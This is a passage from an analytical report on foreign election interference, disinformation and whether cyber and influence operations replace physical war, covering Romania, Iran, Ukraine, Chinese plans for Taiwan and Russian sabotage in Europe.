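The rule-breaking justified an investigation and perhaps a new election. But the court acted only four days after confirming the result, on intelligence that voters could not check, and the government has still not published a full account. This has left a large part of the electorate with a grievance that will be hard to resolve. On the Breakout Scale, the TikTok campaign would reach Category Six because it led to a court ruling, even if it won Georgescu few votes and Russia played only a small part.

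### Accusing protesters of foreign backing

A government facing protests can benefit from suspicion of foreign interference. In *Muddying the Waters*, Chow and Levin (2024) tested how accusations of such interference affect public support, using surveys of 2,563 Americans in 2020 and 2,664 Canadians in 2021. All respondents read about a fictional protest by 5,000 people against an oil pipeline near a community's water supply. About a third then read that there had been no foreign interference. The rest read that their country's intelligence agencies were either 75 or 100 percent certain that a foreign state had secretly helped the protesters.

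| Change after reading about foreign help (percentage points) | United States | Canada |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strongly agree that the government should make concessions | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Strongly disagree that it should make concessions | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| Strongly agree that police should arrest protesters | +6.8 | +8.4 |
| Strongly disagree that police should arrest protesters | −4.1 | −4.9 |

It made no clear difference whether the foreign state was Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway, whether it gave money or training, or whether the help came before or after the protests began. The identity of the protest group did not matter either. People who cared most about the environment were among the most critical of groups that received foreign help, although they presumably agreed with the cause.

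Chow and Levin expected people to doubt the protesters' commitment and to fear for national security. Doubts about commitment explained 18 percent of the lost support for concessions in the United States and 15 percent in Canada, so most of the effect has some other cause. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the comparison group read an assurance that nobody had interfered, which real protesters rarely get. People may also be more sceptical of a politician's accusation than of a joint finding by intelligence agencies.

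Even so, the result is discouraging for an operator who wants a protest movement to grow, because the movement would lose support if the interference were discovered. An operator who only wants a harsher conflict might be satisfied with the arrests.

Politicians can allege interference without good evidence. In 2019 a Belgian minister claimed the intelligence services had told her that foreign powers were directing young people's climate protests. The services soon denied it.

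Iran's leaders used such claims much more systematically during the protests of 2025 and 2026. *Iran's Information Warfare During the December 2025*, from the Israeli research institute ICT, follows their statements on Telegram. On 3 January Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, called the shopkeepers' complaints about the currency justified, but said "mercenaries" were hiding among them. On 9 January, during the deadliest days of the crackdown, he openly accused the United States. Later statements divided the protesters into trained agents and innocent young people misled by them. By 17 January he was blaming President Trump for all the deaths.

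The distinction let the government sympathise with people's poverty while treating anyone who challenged it as an enemy. It also gave the security forces a reason to shoot. Nobody has measured how many Iranians believed the accusations, and the Canadian and American results are a poor guide to a country where many people distrust official news. But covert campaigns such as PRISONBREAK made the accusations easier to believe. This harmed protesters who had no part in the campaigns.

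### What warnings do to trust

Several experiments have tested whether news of interference lowers confidence in elections. In 2020 the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that Americans lost more faith in democracy when a foreign power had helped the other party than when it had helped their own. Even modest interference divided people along party lines. An exposed operation can therefore deepen hostility between parties even if it changed no votes.

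General warnings about disinformation can also do harm. When Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch showed Americans alarming information about it, participants became less satisfied with democracy and more supportive of strict limits on speech. Adding context about the scale of the problem reduced these effects.

Warnings can also make people doubt the truth. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real political videos were fake, and did not help them spot fake ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and true claims.

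A warning about fakes can lead people to reject more real videos than fake ones, because most of what they see is real. Suppose a voter watches 1,000 political videos, of which 10 are fake. If a warning leads her to reject an extra 10 percent of the fakes and an extra 5 percent of the real videos, she avoids one fake and wrongly dismisses about 50 real ones.

Information about how elections work seems to be more effective. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, John Carey and colleagues found that explaining election safeguards in advance increased confidence in the results. These were all survey experiments, so they do not show how long the effects last or whether people behave differently after their side loses an election.

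### Calling real evidence fake

Once people know that AI can fabricate a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation regained some support, and more than those who apologised or stayed silent. The same claim was largely ineffective against video.

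That is reassuring about video, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the result might be different now. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd meeting Kamala Harris at an airport was an AI fake. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and other cameras had recorded them. A similar claim about a secret recording of a private conversation would be harder to disprove, because there would be no such witnesses.

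Doubts about a real video may have contributed to a coup attempt in Gabon in January 2019. The government had released a New Year video message from President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months after a stroke, and opponents suggested it was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the national radio station and said the message had reinforced their doubts about his ability to govern. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours. Later analysis of the video found no evidence of manipulation. Bongo's long absence had already made people suspicious, and the soldiers might have acted anyway.

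### Trump's claims about China

In a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned that American elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, which he lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted the election or miscounted ballots. The Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls. He did not raise the matter publicly when China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September.

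US intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that China had considered trying to change the result of the 2020 presidential election but had not tried, although one senior official thought it had taken some steps against Trump. An allegation of Chinese influence was therefore not absurd, but Trump's evidence did not support the suggestion that the result was unreliable.

Researchers use the term "perception hacking" for foreign operators spreading claims of imaginary interference. A president who makes such claims reaches far more people than a network of fake accounts could, and speaks with the authority of his office. Nobody has published a measurement of how the address affected trust in elections.

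People in both parties hold exaggerated beliefs about interference. In a 2018 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Democrats thought Russia had definitely or probably tampered with vote tallies in 2016. Russia had run an influence campaign and stolen Democratic emails, but investigators found no evidence that it had changed any votes.

### When to expose a campaign

Operators can exploit this tendency to exaggerate. Just before the 2018 midterms, people claiming to represent the Internet Research Agency announced that they controlled thousands of fake accounts and could decide the result. As evidence, they offered nearly a hundred recently created Instagram accounts. Repeating their claim without mentioning how few accounts they had shown would have helped them exaggerate their influence.

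Officials also take a risk when they stay silent about suspected interference. In October 2020 American voters received threatening emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. US officials blamed Iran the next day, before the story had much time to spread. In Romania, by contrast, it is still unclear what state institutions knew about Georgescu's campaign before the vote, according to a political scientist interviewed by Ungureanu and Duca (2026). If officials had enforced the rules on labels and spending in October or early November, the court might never have had to consider annulling the election.

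Canada gave a panel of senior civil servants the power to warn the public if interference threatened a free and fair election. The panel issued no warning during the 2019 or 2021 elections. Journalists later published leaked intelligence about Chinese interference in both, and the government's silence began to look like a cover-up. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that interference had not changed which party won either election, though it might have affected a few individual seats. It also found that the government had been slow to inform the public, and that the controversy had damaged Canadians' trust in their democracy.

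## Whether digital conflict replaces physical war

If hacking and influence operations could break up a rival state, governments would have little reason to send armies. Some military writers therefore expect digital conflict to replace much of physical war. Others think it mostly supports the fighting or goes on separately from it. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are useful tests because the attackers had skilled hackers and still chose to invade or bomb.

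### Gerasimov's article and Chinese plans for Taiwan

In February 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, wrote that non-military means of reaching political goals were often more effective than weapons. In a translation published by HuffPost, he warned that "a perfectly thriving state" could sink into civil war within months or even days. He was thinking mainly of the Arab uprisings of 2011. He described a method that combined political, economic and informational pressure with the population's "protest potential" and covert special forces.

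Gerasimov's article does not support the claim that digital conflict fully replaces physical war, because he kept open force for a later stage, mainly to achieve "final success". Libya, one of his examples, collapsed after months of NATO bombing, and in January 2023 he took personal command of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Western commentators often treat the article as Russia's plan for defeating the West, but Galeotti (2018), the Russia specialist who coined the term "Gerasimov doctrine", regretted it and wrote that no such doctrine exists. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The story of General Gerasimov* (2023) presents the article as a response to what Gerasimov saw as Western aggression, including support for popular uprisings.

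Chinese officers write about "cognitive warfare", meaning attacks on an enemy's perceptions and will to fight. The Diplomat (2024) reported a growing expectation in the Chinese military that deepfakes, AI translation and social media might let it "win without fighting", but judged this unlikely because of technical limits. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) examined military theory essays from the army's newspaper and found that most of the practical uses of AI they discussed were in areas such as decision support and unmanned weapons. Their discussion of cognitive operations was mainly about mass persuasion rather than sudden psychological collapse.

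A more detailed plan appeared in a restricted Chinese military journal in March 2025. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes it as a proposal for capturing a large city, clearly Taipei, by making its people give up. Deepfakes and tailored social media posts would turn residents against their leaders. Chinese forces would also blockade the city, attack its commanders, and bombard runways, electrical substations and sewage works. The cognitive attacks are meant to make the military assault shorter and cheaper, not to replace it. The proposal is not official doctrine, and China has yet to show that its civilian and military agencies could coordinate such a campaign.

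### Gains that build up below the level of war

The American researchers Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue instead that states rarely need cyberattacks to force concessions, because they can use networks to take what they want a little at a time. No single theft or intrusion justifies a war, but over many years the gains can change the balance of power. In February 2025, for example, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a gain that an invasion would have been poorly suited to achieve.

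This is a convincing account of espionage and theft, but an attacker can gain a lot without breaking up the victim. Chinese hackers have taken large amounts of American technology without causing the US government to lose authority over any territory. Distrust might build up in a similar way if foreign campaigns continued for decades. However, a thief can keep a stolen design indefinitely, whereas the effects of AI persuasion faded within months in the experiments that followed people up. An operator would have to keep repeating the work to maintain those effects.

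### Why cyberattacks rarely compel or conquer

In a 2012 article, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially violent, be a means of making an enemy do something, and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack, he argued, met all three criteria. In *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013), a reply to a critic, he added that computer code cannot injure a person directly. An attacker first has to take control of a machine that can.

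Rid's criteria determine whether a cyberattack counts as war, but they don't measure how much harm it does. A campaign that broke up a country without violence would not meet them, but it would still be a catastrophe. In his later book, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Rid accepts that non-violent confrontation may rival or even replace violence in some ways.

Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), asked what an attacker would gain from a cyberattack. A threat works only if the target believes it. Parading a missile doesn't make it less dangerous, but if a government reveals how it would break into a power grid, the grid's operators will fix the flaw. A country also can't give in to an attacker it can't identify, and it has no assurance that giving in would stop the attacks.

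Conquest by cyberattack is difficult because the damage is usually temporary. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941 so that it could seize territory in South-East Asia while the fleet was out of action. Hackers who disabled a fleet for a week would achieve little unless their country had troops ready to attack during that week. Gartzke therefore expects cyberattacks to help militarily strong states more than weak ones that hope to overturn the existing order.

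For destabilisation, the argument about temporary damage matters more than the argument about threats. An attacker who wants a rival to collapse does not need its government to agree to anything, but somebody inside the country would have to exploit the confusion before the damage was repaired.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), compares hacking with older forms of subversion, such as placing a spy in a factory to sabotage it. Both depend on secretly exploiting a system that somebody else built and controls. Maschmeyer argues that this forces attackers to trade off three things:

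- speed, the time from the start of an operation to its effects;
- intensity, how badly it harms each target and how many targets it harms;
- control, over the system itself and over what happens when the attacker interferes with it.

Improving a cyber operation's speed, the size of its effect or the attacker's control over it usually makes the others worse, and an attacker can maximise two at most. Hackers who rush make mistakes, and those who enter more systems are more likely to get caught. To achieve a large and precise effect, they may need years to learn how the target works.

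Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major Russian operations in Ukraine and found that they fitted it. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, had high intensity but very little control. It spread from Ukrainian computers to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. A far more precise attack on Kyiv's electricity supply in December 2016 blacked out part of the city for about an hour.

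AI could most plausibly speed up cyber operations. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm CloudSEK used a language model to repeat an Iranian group's search for poorly protected industrial equipment, and concluded that such work now takes minutes. Models also write code and convincing emails quickly.

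Extra speed could bring extra intensity too, because hackers who prepare faster spend less time at risk of discovery. Suppose that defenders have the same small chance each month of noticing an intruder in any one system. Then

chance of staying hidden = (1 − monthly chance of discovery)^(systems × months)

| Systems entered | Months of preparation | Monthly chance of discovery | Chance of staying hidden |
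|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 12 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 74% |
| 40 | 3 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 4% | 29% |

In a hypothetical example, hackers who use AI to cut their preparation from a year to three months can enter four times as many systems at the same risk. But if AI also makes defenders four times as likely to notice an intruder, the hackers lose that advantage.

Control is harder to improve. In January 2026 hackers targeted people documenting the deaths of Iranian protesters. The security firm HarfangLab thought the hackers had built the campaign quickly with AI, which "could not compensate" for hasty work and a lack of technical understanding. The hackers gained speed but lost control, as Maschmeyer's theory predicts. Political effects are even harder to control. A model may help an attacker switch off a city's power, but it can't predict whether residents will riot, blame a foreign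 enemy or stay calm.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have "limited utility" ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that hacking tends to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Attackers can avoid some of this trade-off by preparing years ahead in peacetime, as Volt Typhoon's hackers seem to have done in American networks, but they may lose their access before they use it.

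In *A new and better quiet option?*, Maschmeyer (2023) distinguished three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government's policy, eroding a country's strength, and overthrowing its government. He concluded that cyber operations are suitable only for erosion. A Lawfare review of his book adds that they are often less effective than traditional subversion, in which a human agent can bribe an official, blackmail a guard or force open a door.

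### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether hacking affected the fighting in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed rebels had been at war with the government since 2014. They collected 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events, counting only those that more than one source had reported. They then used each side's hacking and violence on earlier days to predict what happened next. In simplified form:

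today's events = B₁ × yesterday's events + B₂ × events two days ago + … + elections, ceasefires and holidays + long-term trend

"Events" refers to four daily counts, which are the acts of violence and the cyberattacks by each side. If hacking forced the enemy to hold back, one side's violence should fall after a surge in the other side's cyberattacks.

The two sides' violence was clearly connected. When rebel attacks increased, government attacks also rose, peaking about two days later. After 30 days, rebel violence accounted for 7 percent of the variation in government violence, and government violence accounted for 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence. Cyberattacks accounted for at most 2 percent, and that estimate was very uncertain. The hackers on each side did not respond noticeably to each other.

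The same method gave a similar result for Syria's civil war, with 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016. Most of the cyberattacks in both wars were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it failed, so the study is a weak test of more serious operations. It also left out pure propaganda and long-running espionage. Only about 44 percent of Ukrainians had internet access at the time. Some experts whom Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed thought Russia preferred spying on Ukrainian networks to disrupting them.

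The two researchers compare hacking with air power in the First World War, when armies used planes for reconnaissance but had not yet learned how much else aircraft could do. Their result may therefore become outdated as armies get better at combining hacking with other attacks.

Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, asked whether states use hacking to avoid fighting. According to *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), an article that summarises their research, they examined rival states' cyber and military campaigns between 2000 and 2010 and found that states mostly used the two independently. Hackers may need months to find a way in, so their work is hard to coordinate with an army's timetable. The two also serve different purposes, since hacking is good for stealing secrets and armies are good for taking land.

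Kostyuk and Gartzke did find an indirect connection between cyber and conventional conflict, in that countries with more internet access were involved in more of the former and less of the latter. They think this is because modern economies depend less on land and more on information, so states have less to gain from conquest. If they are right, this economic change leads to both more hacking and less war, and hacking itself does not prevent war. Countries with more internet access also tend to be richer and trade more, and these effects are difficult to separate statistically.

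Cyberattacks have replaced physical attacks in individual cases. The best known is Stuxnet, a program probably made by the United States and Israel, which damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010. The two governments seem to have used it as an alternative to Israeli air strikes. It delayed Iran's enrichment work somewhat, but in June 2025 both countries bombed Natanz.

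### Ukraine after the 2022 invasion

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some observers thought it might rely on hacking instead, and a senior American official suggested it could choose a large cyber and disinformation campaign. In January, hackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian websites and planted destructive software on government computers. In February they disrupted the country's biggest bank, which restored its services within hours. Russia had been hacking Ukraine and spreading propaganda there for eight years without getting the political concessions it wanted.

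On the first day of Russia's invasion, hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military relied on, and knocked thousands of German wind turbines offline. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack disrupted communications at the front. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian forces a clearer advantage in the battle for Kyiv. Carnegie concluded that Russian cyberattacks might have helped modestly at the start of the war but had done negligible damage since.

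A more serious attack followed in December 2023, when hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, some for days. People queued for other companies' SIM cards but did not revolt.

Counts of attacks give little idea of their effect. The CyberPeace Institute had recorded more than 650 pro-Russian attacks by mid-2025, none of them decisive on the battlefield, according to Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. *Russia-Ukraine*, by the security company CybelAngel, counts 2,824 attacks on Ukraine in 2024 and 2025 alone. The totals differ so much partly because organisations disagree about what to count.

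Armies may also leave networks alone because they need them. *Strategic Interdependence* (Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) found that internet outages in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 were more likely while troops were advancing quickly. When the front was static, both sides had reasons to keep the internet running, including to coordinate their own forces and spy on the enemy's.

A second Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that Russian hackers chose mainly civilian targets because they presumed Ukrainian society was fragile. Russian missiles have since tested that presumption with blackouts far worse than those caused by the 2015 cyberattack on the grid. From October 2022 they repeatedly left millions of people without electricity, often in winter. Ukrainians did not turn on their government over the blackouts, although they were still willing to protest. In July 2025 thousands marched against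 a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies, and parliament reversed it within two weeks.

An anonymous attack in peacetime might unite people less than Russia's missiles united Ukrainians. But Ukraine's experience suggests that prolonged hardship does not automatically turn people against their government.

### The Iranian wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the war lasted twelve days. Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group widely linked to Israel, disrupted the state-owned Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency held by an Iranian exchange. Iran's government cut off most internet access. The hacks caused trouble for bank customers, but the bombing killed senior commanders and damaged nuclear sites. The PRISONBREAK network's calls for an uprising during the war failed to produce one.

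Supporters of both Iran and Israel spread AI fakes during their war. *The First AI War*, by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, describes false scenes of Tel Aviv in ruins and of Iranians cheering for Israel. The official X account of the Tehran Times posted a video of Tel Aviv's destruction from a TikTok account that specialises in such fakes. Iranian state media also claimed for weeks that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 jets, then withdrew the claim on television on 10 July.

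Much of this material was meant to make Iran look strong, so it is poor evidence of an attempt to break up Israel. On the first day of the bombing, Factnameh found none of the usual recycled pictures, because Iranians were posting so many real ones. Some people then dismissed real pictures as fakes.

The next war was much larger. On 28 February 2026, weeks after Iran's government had crushed the January protests, the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. The government was still in power at the end of June, and there is no sign that hacking or online messages set off a revolt during the bombing.

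Recorded Future, a security company, found that AI had sped up Iran's existing cyber and influence operations but had not created new kinds. One group reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for attacking an American vehicle-tracking service. Iran's most significant military effects came from older methods, such as missile and drone attacks and the disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

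AI helped Iran most with online propaganda. Iranian diplomats' accounts, which often posted AI-made jokes about American leaders, got nearly a billion views in 50 days. In another campaign, 47 fake accounts got more than 40 million views for videos of invented American military funerals and distressed soldiers. The diplomats' accounts therefore got about 25 times as many views as the fake ones. Recorded Future does not report how many viewers were American, or whether the videos changed anyone's mind about the war.

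The war also changed how Iran used its fake Western accounts. Tuquero (2026) describes about 60 accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, some posing as Latina women from Texas or as people from the British Isles. They had built followings by posting about issues such as immigration and Scottish independence. After the first strikes, the operators gave up this slow attempt to exploit divisions and used the accounts to support Iran's government in the war.

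AI fakes could also harm the side that used them. Officials said a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people. An Iranian embassy then posted an AI-made picture of a child's bloody backpack. An expert whom Tuquero interviewed said such fakes helped people deny that the bombing had happened.

These wars are an imperfect guide to what could happen in a large democracy. Iran's rulers could shut down the internet and shoot protesters, which would be much harder for an elected government. But many Iranians already wanted their rulers gone and had risked their lives to say so. A foreign campaign against the United States or India would target a less desperate public, without an air force destroying the government's headquarters.

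### Sabotage in Europe

Russian sabotage in Europe comes closer to replacing war. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham. German officials said one could have brought down a plane if it had ignited in flight, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. In March 2024, men burned a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, a young Briton who had been in contact with Russia's Wagner mercenary group on Telegram, received a 17-year sentence. Norway's security service blamed Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam for about four hours in April 2025. The incident did no serious damage.

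The think tank CSIS counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 the year before. The attacks are cheap, and Russia can deny them. They can make European governments pay for guards, repairs and investigations without Russia sending soldiers across a NATO border. The target also has trouble deciding how to respond, since NATO's members would be unlikely to go to war over a burnt warehouse. An article in War on the Rocks argues that attackers can exploit uncertainty in international law by keeping destructive cyber operations below the level of an armed attack.

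AI might help Russia find recruits, but people still have to carry the parcels and light the fires. The attacks have also been small compared with Russia's open use of force, such as the more than 700 drones it sent against Ukraine in a single night in July 2025. Sabotage on a similar scale would be impossible to deny and might lead to the war Russia was trying to avoid. Even a smaller attack might have led to war by accident if it had caused a cargo plane to crash into a German city.

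The sabotage has also achieved little politically. European governments kept supporting Ukraine, and in June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise defence-related spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Some voters may have become more reluctant to help Ukraine, but it would be hard to separate the effect of a few fires from tiredness with a long war. No European government lost control of any territory because of the attacks.

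It is also unclear how much war the sabotage has replaced. Russia probably would not have openly attacked Germany or Britain in 2024, because both belong to a nuclear-armed alliance and most of Russia's army was in Ukraine. If so, Russia has added sabotage to its physical war in Ukraine, and NATO's ability to fight back is the main reason it has not invaded the countries it sabotages.
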